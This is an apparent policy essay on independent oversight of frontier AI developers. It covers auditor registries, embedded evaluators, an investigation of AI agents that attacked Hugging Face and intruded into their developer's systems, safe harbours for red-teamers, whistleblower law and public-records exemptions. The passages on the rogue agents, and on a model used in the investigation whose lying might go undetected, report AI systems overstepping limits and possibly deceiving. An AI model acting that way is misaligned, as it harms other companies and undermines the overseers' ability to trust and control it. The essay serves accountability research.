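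California took a voluntary approach in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed two bills. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency. SB 813 governs organisations that assess whether AI systems comply with state law. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes the scheme as voluntary. The state's Government Operations Agency will direct the scheme from 1 January. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee calls the verifiers "super-auditors" because they would judge whether a system goes beyond the legal minimum.

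A reckless developer can decline to hire an auditor. The registry may turn out to be the more useful part, because a state with a list of qualified auditors could later assign them to companies and charge the companies a fee. That would be fairly close to the Gujarat system. California hasn't done this, but most of the administrative work would already be finished.

New York's centre at Binghamton University has the most independent funding. SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation's First Independent AI Research Center* (2026) describes a $30 million gift from donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg LP, and a $25 million investment from the state. Binghamton University says the gift pays for the centre's leadership, researchers and research, including work on technical tools to make AI safe in daily life. It therefore funds research rather than audits. The centre will also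 help the state's AI office, DIGIT, review developers' frameworks, but it can do that without access to their models. Unless New York gives the centre a right to enter companies or test their systems, its independence won't help it learn much more than a careful member of the public could.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring in "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of its own risk assessors.

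NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR's access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions, and METR can challenge these in public without revealing the redacted material. The right to object publicly is valuable because publicizing an unreasonable redaction would embarrass Anthropic.

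Anthropic's other evaluators have much weaker terms. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, so it is probably the best-placed outsider to judge a claim like the one about CB-2. But it is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, where evaluators need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio has published a pilot review of the previous report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after this one. Anthropic should do so, because the public most needs an outside opinion on the material it can't see.

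Faculty belongs to the consulting company Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Faculty's work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Faculty may well do honest work, but Accenture would have a lot to lose from a damning report.

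OpenAI's promise is harder to assess because the October reports describe detailed terms only for Anthropic. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, citing the risk of leaking trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open in negotiations, according to one of Reuters' sources.

### Six days at OpenAI

The August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows in unusual detail what outsiders get when a company invites them in. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigators' working conditions. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research. Both organisations work on AI safety.

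The outside evaluators spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August, instead of the two originally planned. For the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts of the agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back for a third visit and supplied a much broader set. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and a copy of the agents' messages to each other. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

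The investigators revised their report substantially after each of their two return visits. If OpenAI had ended the investigation after the second visit, the public account would have been based on about a fifth of the transcripts. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators back, but it alone decided whether they could return.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation requires running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, investigators got the interviews and most of the transcripts. They couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't access it either. Restricting access to a model that had just attacked another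 company was sensible, but it prevented the investigators from testing whether the model would do the same thing, or something worse, in other circumstances. The agreed scope also excluded how training had produced the behaviour.

OpenAI limited the period under investigation to 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier misbehaviour in training and the agents' later intrusions into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI and the investigators, from METR and Redwood, agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. None covered whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the security breach extended, or whether the company's planned fixes would work. OpenAI published its own report on the same day, after engaging advisers including the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. The investigators hadn't seen that report and didn't vouch for it.

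The three evaluators also had far more material than they could read, so they used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose agents took part in the attack. They found that it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have. Relying on a model involved in the attack is a serious weakness, and evaluators will keep facing it as the volume of evidence grows. Using another company's model to recheck a sample would help.

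OpenAI had a lot of control over publication. Wijk and colleagues could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. The investigators also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. They state at the top of the public version that, apart from redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

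METR and Redwood took no payment, although OpenAI supplied about $400,000 in free computing credits for the analysis. The greater threat to their independence was their worry, acknowledged in a footnote, that they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They say this influenced some of their judgement calls on drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, and I see no reason to doubt them, but evaluators who depend on invitations have a motive to be polite even when unpaid.

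One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive". The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has when it investigates American plane crashes, and a law requiring companies to grant it after severe incidents if they won't volunteer. That seems right when the incident is an attack on another company. An aircraft manufacturer helps the NTSB collect facts, but it doesn't decide which questions the board asks or what the final report contains.

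### Researchers whom nobody invited

Much useful testing comes from people who have no contract with the developer. They find jailbreaks or unexpected behaviour in the public product and publish their findings. They are largely independent because no developer chose them, but a developer can close their accounts or threaten to sue.

An automated system may ban a researcher who tests whether a chatbot will explain a dangerous procedure, because the researcher looks much like someone who wants the procedure. The artist Reid Southen lost his accounts with the image generator Midjourney after he showed that it could reproduce frames from well-known films. In its terms at the time, Midjourney also threatened to pursue users for the cost of copyright infringement they knowingly committed. Researchers may also worry about breaking computer-hacking laws, because companies' terms often forbid attempts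 to get around safeguards.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to take legal action against good-faith research that follows the established rules for disclosing security flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises not to close the researcher's account for that work. A researcher needs both, because a company that has promised not to sue could still cut off access to the model.

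Legal protection for good-faith research depends on who decides what counts as good faith. When the paper came out, Meta and Anthropic offered some protection but reserved this decision to their own "sole discretion", so they could withdraw it from anyone whose findings they disliked. OpenAI had gone further by extending its legal protection to academic safety research, though the exact scope was unclear. These policies are more than two years old and companies can change them at any time, so researchers should save a copy of the current terms before starting.

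Many speakers at an October 2024 workshop wanted stronger protections for third-party evaluators, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024). The post contrasts AI with software security, where researchers already have legal protections and companies pay bounties for flaws. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and colleagues, also proposes a standard form for reporting flaws and better ways to send reports to every affected developer. Sharing reports this way would help because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others.

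Developers can reasonably object that criminals will call themselves researchers. A safe harbour should therefore require people to report dangerous flaws privately first, stay out of other users' data and avoid publishing instructions for weapons. An independent panel could settle disputes about whether someone followed these rules. But even a generous safe harbour only protects people who test the public product, and it gives them no access to the model's internals or the company's records.

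### Cost, leaks and the shortage of auditors

Cost is the weakest objection to audits for companies of this size. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, a $5 million audit would cost 0.01% of revenue. Even for the smallest company that Illinois covers, with revenue just above $500 million, a $1 million audit would cost about 0.2%. The demand on staff time is probably a bigger burden, especially during an incident, when the engineers an auditor wants to interview are busy fixing the problem.

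Leaks are a more serious worry. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers, and every extra person with access is another target. But Casper and colleagues describe several ways to limit the risk. An auditor can write her tests on a mock version of the model and then send them to run on the real one, so the weights never leave the company's servers. For more sensitive work, she can go to the company's offices, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Casper and colleagues also suggest that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on secrets, because developers constantly recruit each other's researchers. The risk of leaks justifies controls on what an auditor can copy, but it doesn't justify letting a company approve her conclusions.

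The shortage of auditors is the hardest problem to solve. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who said of METR's team at Anthropic that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argued that they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents and that the rest would go unread. He is probably right, though six people with access can still find problems that nobody outside the company could.

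The shortage also makes independence harder. Other industries often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the audit firm's fees. If a firm audited only the five best-known frontier developers and each paid the same, each would provide 20%. The firm would need at least seven equal clients to get below 15%. Many people with the right skills also hold shares in the companies they would audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests barring lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company under audit, while letting others with disclosed shares do narrower work on the team. It also suggests that audit firms take clients outside frontier AI.

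For now, outside evaluation depends heavily on METR. It tested Mythos 5.1, supplied two of the three investigators at OpenAI, is investigating Anthropic's own incidents and has six people inside the company. If METR made a systematic mistake, or grew too friendly with the companies that let it in, few others would have enough access to notice. Illinois developers have until 2028 to find auditors, and the state could use that time to train and vet more auditors. If it doesn't, developers will probably hire large accounting and consulting firms, which have plenty of staff but would need to get AI expertise from elsewhere, quite possibly from METR.

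## Protecting employees and outside critics who speak

An auditor may need months to discover that a developer cut a safety test short, but the people who ran the test already know. Whether they tell anyone else depends partly on what they risk by talking. A developer can fire an employee or sue a former one. Until May 2024, OpenAI could also threaten to take back equity that former employees had already earned.

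### OpenAI's exit agreements

That month the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement with a lifelong non-disparagement clause. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, which they had already earned by working there. William Saunders, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later told a Senate committee that people who signed couldn't tell anyone they had, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. This secrecy also misled the public, who couldn't tell a researcher who had signed from one who had no complaints.

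Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher, refused to sign, even though he risked losing nearly $2 million of equity. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that press coverage made the company back down and that the law offered him little protection. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he hadn't known about the provision and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Piper then published corporate documents, signed by Altman, that gave the company the power to do so. Within a week of her first story, OpenAI began releasing former employees from the clause, unless the promise not to criticise was mutual. Altman may well be right that OpenAI never used the power, but the threat could still keep people quiet.

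In July 2024 an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that his company, like OpenAI, had used non-disparagement clauses, which were part of its standard severance agreements. He said that Anthropic was removing the clauses and wouldn't enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Kokotajlo and Saunders among them, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, whereas many of the risks that worried them weren't illegal. They asked AI companies to make four promises:

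1. not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away vested benefits;
2. to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
3. to let staff raise concerns in public too, as long as they protect trade secrets;
4. not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

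The last request is the most contentious because it would sometimes let an employee decide that the public needs to see the company's secrets. OpenAI's retreat over the exit agreements met only part of the first request, and a company that voluntarily drops a clause can reinstate it.

### Whom California protects

SB 53, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), has a separate chapter on employees. It bars a frontier developer from punishing a "covered employee" for certain reports or using a contract to prevent those reports. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

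A covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager above her, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. She needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules, for example by publishing a false statement about such a risk.

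SB 53 protects an employee who sends a damning test result to the Attorney General, but not one who sends it to the press or the public. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law makes no explicit exception even for imminent danger. It is also unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority".

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports from covered employees. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and response. Every quarter, it must show the reports and responses to its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. Within the company, this comes fairly close to meeting the letter's second request, since it prevents executives from telling the board that nobody complained. But LawAI notes that nothing explicitly stops a company from trying to work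 out who sent a report, which would be easy if only a dozen people ran the biology tests. The channel also requires only a good-faith belief, while the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause, so an employee could use the channel properly and still have no claim under this chapter if the company identified and fired her.

Employees often struggle to prove why a company fired them. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that the firing had nothing to do with her complaints and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies discriminating, and outsiders have no good way to tell who is right.

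SB 53 makes such disputes easier for an employee to win. She has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons. She can ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues, and the court must consider whether the company's conduct would deter her colleagues from speaking up. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers. But these rules wouldn't cover a dispute about child safety unless the employee had also reported a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53.

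### Where the law falls short

Early drafts of SB 53 would have protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to San Francisco Public Press. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, weeks before the governor signed the bill, limited the protections to "covered employees". Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said afterwards he couldn't recall the details. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, said companies had pressed Wiener's team over trade secrets and bad publicity.

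A covered employee may report danger from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a "foreseeable" risk, so she can speak up before anything happens. The newspaper appears to misread the law when it concludes that most employees are protected only after someone has been hurt. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require harm, but the definition of such an incident mainly determines which employees the law covers.

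The critics have a stronger case about the size of the danger, which has to meet SB 53's test of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths wouldn't meet that test, and a risk of hundreds of deaths at different times and places might not either. A cyberattack that a human directs generally doesn't count either.

Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that the law requires employees to have more than a good-faith concern. LawAI considers "reasonable cause to believe" a standard that is friendly to employees and matches existing California law. That seems right, since an employee doesn't have to prove that more than 50 people will die. But with a new kind of risk, she may not know whether it is reasonable to expect 5 deaths or 500, and the company's lawyers will ask how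 she arrived at her number.

The threshold matters more because the company doesn't have to give the warning itself. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* criticises the requirement that a developer summarise its risk assessments but not report the specifics of a danger before harm has occurred. That leaves the warning to an ill-defined group of employees, who risk their careers by giving it.

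Penalties are also low. LawAI puts the state's fine for retaliation at up to $10,000 per violation, which a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every six seconds. The employee's own lawsuit is a bigger threat, although Luskin notes that SB 53 doesn't specify back pay or compensatory damages and doesn't stop employers from forcing such disputes into private arbitration.

California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, covers every employee and closes much of the gap in coverage. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises it as a ban on stopping or punishing employees who give information to certain recipients, or testify before a public body, about something they reasonably believe breaks the law. SB 53 expressly preserves this law and also made many safety failures illegal. A developer's receptionist can therefore report that her company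 published a false safety claim, missed the deadline for reporting an incident or ignored its own safety framework. The special chapter is needed mainly for dangers that break no law.

Neither California law covers contractors. Developers use contractors to look for dangerous behaviour before release, so some of the people most likely to find a problem lack these laws' protection.

### Europe and the federal bill

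The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects far more people than California does, including contractors, former workers, board members and job applicants. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for someone else's report.

The EU Whistleblower Directive also protects some people who go public. They must first have reported to the authorities and seen no appropriate action within the time limit, normally three months. They can skip that step if they reasonably believe that the public faces imminent danger, or that reporting would lead to retaliation or achieve nothing. This protection is close to the fourth request in the *Right to Warn* letter. Its main weakness is that it covers only breaches of EU law, so it wouldn't apply to someone who disclosed a danger that the AI Act allows.

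Someone who works in San Francisco under a California contract may also find it hard to use a European law against her employer. She can still use the reporting tool that the EU's AI Office opened in November 2025, though anonymity may be her only protection if the law doesn't cover her. The tool accepts encrypted, anonymous reports and lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who sent them.

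The United States has no federal law of this kind for AI companies. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would ban discrimination against people who report "AI security vulnerabilities or AI violations". According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), violations would include a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger that AI may pose to public safety. Federal law has for decades used a similar test for government employees, with no threshold of 50 casualties.

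| | SB 53's special protection | California's general law | EU directive | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | All employees | Current and former workers, contractors, board members and others | Current and former employees, independent contractors |
| What they can report | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Any breach of law | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | Security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
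| To whom | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Government agencies, managers, some colleagues, public inquiries | The employer, national authorities, EU bodies | Congress, the Justice Department, managers |
| Going public | Not listed | Not listed | Protected on certain conditions | Not listed |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force | Applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Pending |

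The bill's remedies are much stronger than California's. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, an unofficial summary, says that a worker who suffered retaliation could win back her job and collect double back pay. The bill would also stop companies from forcing these cases into arbitration.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has plenty of support but has made almost no progress in Congress. Grassley says restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements discourage reports, and 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the responsible Senate committee in favour of the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* from the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

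In late September Grassley tried to get his bill through the Senate by unanimous consent, which needs no recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. According to KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026), senators from both parties blocked a string of bills that week by objecting, before leaving to campaign. Grassley's bill was still pending on 5 November. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The defence bill is its best remaining chance this year. After that Grassley will be in the minority, but Coons and the bill's other Democratic sponsors could take it up.

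### Three people with something to report

Suppose a safety tester at a large developer in California sees a biology result that her managers dismissed. The company then publishes a system card saying the model falls below its danger threshold, and she sends the result to the Attorney General.

She is in the strongest position an employee can have, because she is almost certainly a covered employee, the Attorney General is a listed recipient, and a materially false statement about catastrophic risk violates SB 53. She is protected even if she is wrong, as long as she has reasonable cause. But SB 53 excuses a statement that the company made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, so she should also report who saw the result and how they explained it away. Federal trade-secret law also gives her immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report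 a suspected violation of law.

If she worked for a contractor, California's protection against retaliation would not cover her. The EU directive would, but only if the false claim also broke the AI Act, for example because the company had repeated it to the Commission in reply to a formal request. The federal bill would also cover her if she could show a breach of federal law or a failure to respond to a danger, though she would be safer if she reported to the Justice Department as well.

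An engineer who maintains servers and has no safety duties might notice, a few weeks before an attack like the one on Hugging Face, that agents under test can reach the open internet. Sayidali and colleagues use a similar example and find it unclear whether current laws would protect the employee.

If the developer's framework promises to keep such agents in a sealed environment, the engineer would be reporting a breach of law, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, and the general California statute would protect him. If the framework promises only to "take appropriate precautions", he would have to base his report on the danger itself. He could argue that anyone who secures servers helps to manage the risk of an incident, which LawAI considers a possible reading of "covered employee". Even then he would have to expect a catastrophe, and the July attack isn't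 known to have injured anyone. A vague framework therefore makes it harder to punish the company and also leaves its employees less protected from retaliation.

The engineer would be better protected in New York, whose general law covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that this can include significant harm to even one person. The federal bill would give him similar protection nationwide.

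Finally, if a researcher who has left a developer writes an essay arguing that the company is reckless, California's whistleblower laws won't protect her, because they cover reports only to listed recipients and the public isn't one. The federal bill wouldn't protect her either. But if she used only public facts and signed no promise to stay silent, she doesn't need that protection, because a company can't successfully sue someone merely for a harsh opinion.

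Her contract matters far more than any whistleblower law. SB 53 bans agreements that prevent reports to the listed recipients, but it doesn't ban a promise never to criticise the company in public, which OpenAI used to extract. Under another California law, in force since 2022, a separation agreement can't stop someone from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. Legislators wrote that law mainly with harassment in mind, but its wording covers any conduct the employee reasonably believes is illegal. It might protect a passage about a false system card, but is less likely to protect one about the company's attitude to human extinction.

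An employee who wants to publish an essay can limit it to her opinions and the public evidence for them, and send any confidential documents that show a breach of law to the Attorney General. She can also testify at a public hearing, because California's general whistleblower law protects employees who testify about lawbreaking before a public body that is holding an inquiry. Such testimony is the closest thing to protected public speech that California offers her, but it depends on legislators being willing to hold the hearing, and a former employee should ask a lawyer whether the law covers her.

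### What Jacob Coxon's resignation achieved

In the second week of September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the AI industry. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing ahead irresponsibly and warned that people could lose control of AI. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, wrote on X that Coxon was "correct" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans."

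The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reports that the warnings drew a broader response than earlier ones from staff at the two companies. Patty Murray, the top Democrat on the Senate committee that allocates federal money, called for new rules, as did Chris Murphy and Mark Kelly, Democratic senators mentioned as presidential candidates. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special House session on AI. Ted Cruz, whose committee oversees the Commerce Department, said he was working on a bill with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

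Coxon spoke when politicians were already worried, and he gave them an occasion to say so. Thune had told Reuters in July that he had been working on legislation "for quite a while". Senators Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI the week Coxon spoke, but they asked about what its agents had done. Governor Newsom signed a law on AI auditors that Wednesday, but the legislature had already passed it. After its agents had gone rogue, OpenAI linked its call for national safety rules to the danger of AI speeding up its own development. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll later said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, but by 1 December Lau and colleagues still found it unclear what form any action in Congress would take.

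Piper's documents got a much more concrete result in 2024 because they showed one company doing one indefensible thing, which it could stop within days. Coxon made a judgement about a whole industry, and no document could settle it. Such a judgement can still be valuable, since he had seen the work from inside and gave up his job over it. But the public had to decide how much to trust him, and even colleagues who shared his fears could disagree about whether the companies were behaving responsibly.

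California's list of protected reports covers neither Coxon's accusation nor Hubinger's post. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic when he wrote the post, so he depended on his employer's tolerance. A company could earn some trust by promising in writing to tolerate such statements.

### Subpoenas and lawsuits against critics

A developer can't fire outside critics, but they usually have much less money for lawyers. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, by NBC News's count. It sent them as part of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company over its plan to restructure.

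Nathan Calvin of Encode said that a sheriff's deputy served him with a subpoena from OpenAI at home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53, a bill Encode was then supporting, including messages with legislators and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said that his subpoena covered every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring. He also said that the dispute made it hard for the group to get insurance.

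Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had involved itself in the case by filing a brief supporting Musk's position. He thought it fair to ask who funded the group and whether it had coordinated with Musk, and said that using a deputy to deliver a subpoena was routine. Both groups denied taking money from Musk.

OpenAI had good reason to ask who funded Encode, since the public and the court would want to know if a rival were secretly paying for a supposedly independent campaign. But OpenAI could have asked only for a list of donors and any messages with Musk or his staff. A group's discussions of a safety bill with legislators have little to do with who funded a lawsuit, and a former employee who thinks OpenAI may read her messages to a watchdog will probably stop sending them. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem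 great" and that saying so was possibly a risk to his career.

Courts can limit demands for private messages. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the federal appeals court for California held that the First Amendment may protect a campaign's private messages. If handing them over would discourage people from taking part, the side requesting them must show that they are highly relevant and that it can't get the information elsewhere. This is a good rule, but a small nonprofit has to hire a lawyer to invoke it.

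A developer could also sue a critic for defamation. The best-known American developers would probably count as public figures, so they would have to prove that the critic knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. Most critics would win under that standard, but a lawsuit can still exhaust a small group's resources long before a verdict. A suit brought for that purpose is a SLAPP, or strategic lawsuit against public participation.

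California lets the target of such a suit ask the court to dismiss it early. She must first show that the suit arises from speech on a public issue. The company must then show that it has a realistic chance of winning. Demands for documents normally stop until the court rules. If the company fails, it pays her legal fees.

Two cases brought by X, the social media company that later merged with xAI, show how much it matters where a suit is filed. In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in California after the group published research on hate speech on the platform. X based the case on how the group had collected its data, but a federal judge concluded that X wanted to punish the group for its speech and dismissed the case in March 2024 under California's anti-SLAPP law. X chose a federal court in Texas to sue Media Matters, a press watchdog, over a report about advertisements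 next to Nazi posts. The federal appeals court that covers Texas doesn't let defendants use the state's anti-SLAPP law. The judge let that case proceed in 2024, and Media Matters laid off staff that spring.

More than thirty US states now have some kind of anti-SLAPP law, but there is no federal one, so a company can look for a court in a state where protection is weak or absent. The EU adopted a directive in 2024 that lets courts dismiss clearly unfounded cross-border suits early, and member states had until May 2026 to put it into national law. These laws wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's subpoenas, because OpenAI wasn't suing the nonprofits. The researchers' safe harbours wouldn't have either, since they cover people who test a product. Judges could close this gap by requiring a party that subpoenas a nonprofit over the nonprofit's public advocacy to pay the nonprofit's costs, unless the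 documents matter to the case.

### Secrets and false accusations

Developers have a fair case for stopping employees from publishing training methods or prompts from biology tests. Encode's Gandhi defended the narrower SB 53 partly as a way to protect trade secrets. He told San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had protection, many more of them might use it unfairly.

That is a reason to be careful about publication, but a weak reason to exclude contractors from reporting to the Attorney General. According to the newspaper's comparison, federal laws for aviation, cars and railways protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard, and those industries have trade secrets too. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public-records requests and requires officials to strongly consider trade secrets before passing a report on. A confidential report to an official exposes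 the company to much less risk than a leak does, whether it comes from an employee or a contractor.

False accusations do more damage when they are made in public. An employee may see one alarming result without knowing that a colleague reran the test and found a mistake, and a headline can hurt the company or a named scientist long before the mistake becomes known. Whistleblower laws partly deal with this by requiring reasonable cause, which excludes deliberate lies and wild guesses. The company can also reply, for example by publishing the second test, and it usually has a much larger audience than its accuser.

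The European approach balances these interests better than the Californian one. An employee normally has to give an authority the chance to act before going public, which lets someone competent check the accusation and protects real secrets. But she can go public if the authority does nothing, or immediately if people are in imminent danger. California could add the same rule to SB 53, extend it to contractors, and replace the threshold of 50 casualties with the federal bill's standard of a "substantial and specific" danger.

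A developer can act before the legislature does by publishing its standard exit agreement, promising never to make equity depend on silence, and releasing everyone who has already signed a clause against criticism. It could still protect its trade secrets with an ordinary confidentiality clause. Because the old OpenAI agreement also barred signers from mentioning the agreement itself, the promise should explicitly allow former employees to say what they signed. Journalists could then ask them whether the company had kept its word.

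## Getting information from regulators and government testers

Unlike a former employee, a government agency usually has to answer a journalist's questions, because public-records laws let anyone request its documents and require it to justify a refusal. These laws don't apply to private developers, so people can use them to get a developer's records only if an overseer holds a copy.

| Record | What an outsider could learn from it | Main obstacle |
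|---|---|---|
| Testing agreement | What the testers may see, and whether the developer can stop them publishing | Commercial confidentiality |
| Evaluation results | Whether the government's findings match the system card | Commercial confidentiality, national security |
| Incident reports | When the developer knew, and what it told officials | Special exemptions in state AI laws |
| Meeting records | Who lobbied officials, and about what | Officials who take no notes or delete messages |
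| Staff interests | Whether an official could profit from a decision | Privacy rules, especially for junior staff |
| Decisions not to enforce | Why an overseer dropped a complaint | Exemptions for investigations |

Information about decisions not to enforce is probably the hardest to get, because an official who does nothing may leave no document. California's Attorney General wouldn't say whether he was investigating the Midas Project's February complaint, and state law lets him withhold investigation files even after a case ends. Legislators could require enforcers to publish how many complaints they received, investigated and dropped, and the usual reasons for dropping them. That would expose an inactive office without naming a company that had done nothing wrong.

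### How California closed its records

SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models, and employees' reports from the California Public Records Act. Without the exemption, an official who received a request would have to read the document and release any parts the ordinary exemptions didn't cover. The state can now withhold the entire document, no matter how old it is.

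California's constitution requires legislators to explain any new limit on access to public records. The Legislature did so in one sentence, finding that these documents "may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response" to an incident.

The short description on the state's form might reveal a security hole that is still open, but companies eventually close such holes, so this risk is a weak reason for withholding every incident report forever. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face attack about six weeks after it happened. If that was safe to publish, a paragraph about a similar incident is unlikely to stay dangerous for years.

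The legislators' reason applies better to internal-use summaries than to employees' reports, since the summaries may describe what an unreleased model can do and how it might evade its monitors. The legislators' finding leaves out the best argument for withholding employees' reports. Only a few people may have known what a report describes, so removing the author's name wouldn't hide who wrote it.

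The public gets two annual reports instead of the documents, starting on 1 January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services will summarise incidents, and the Attorney General will summarise employees' reports. Both offices must anonymise and combine the information, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Neither report has to cover the internal-use summaries, so the public may not even learn how many the state received.

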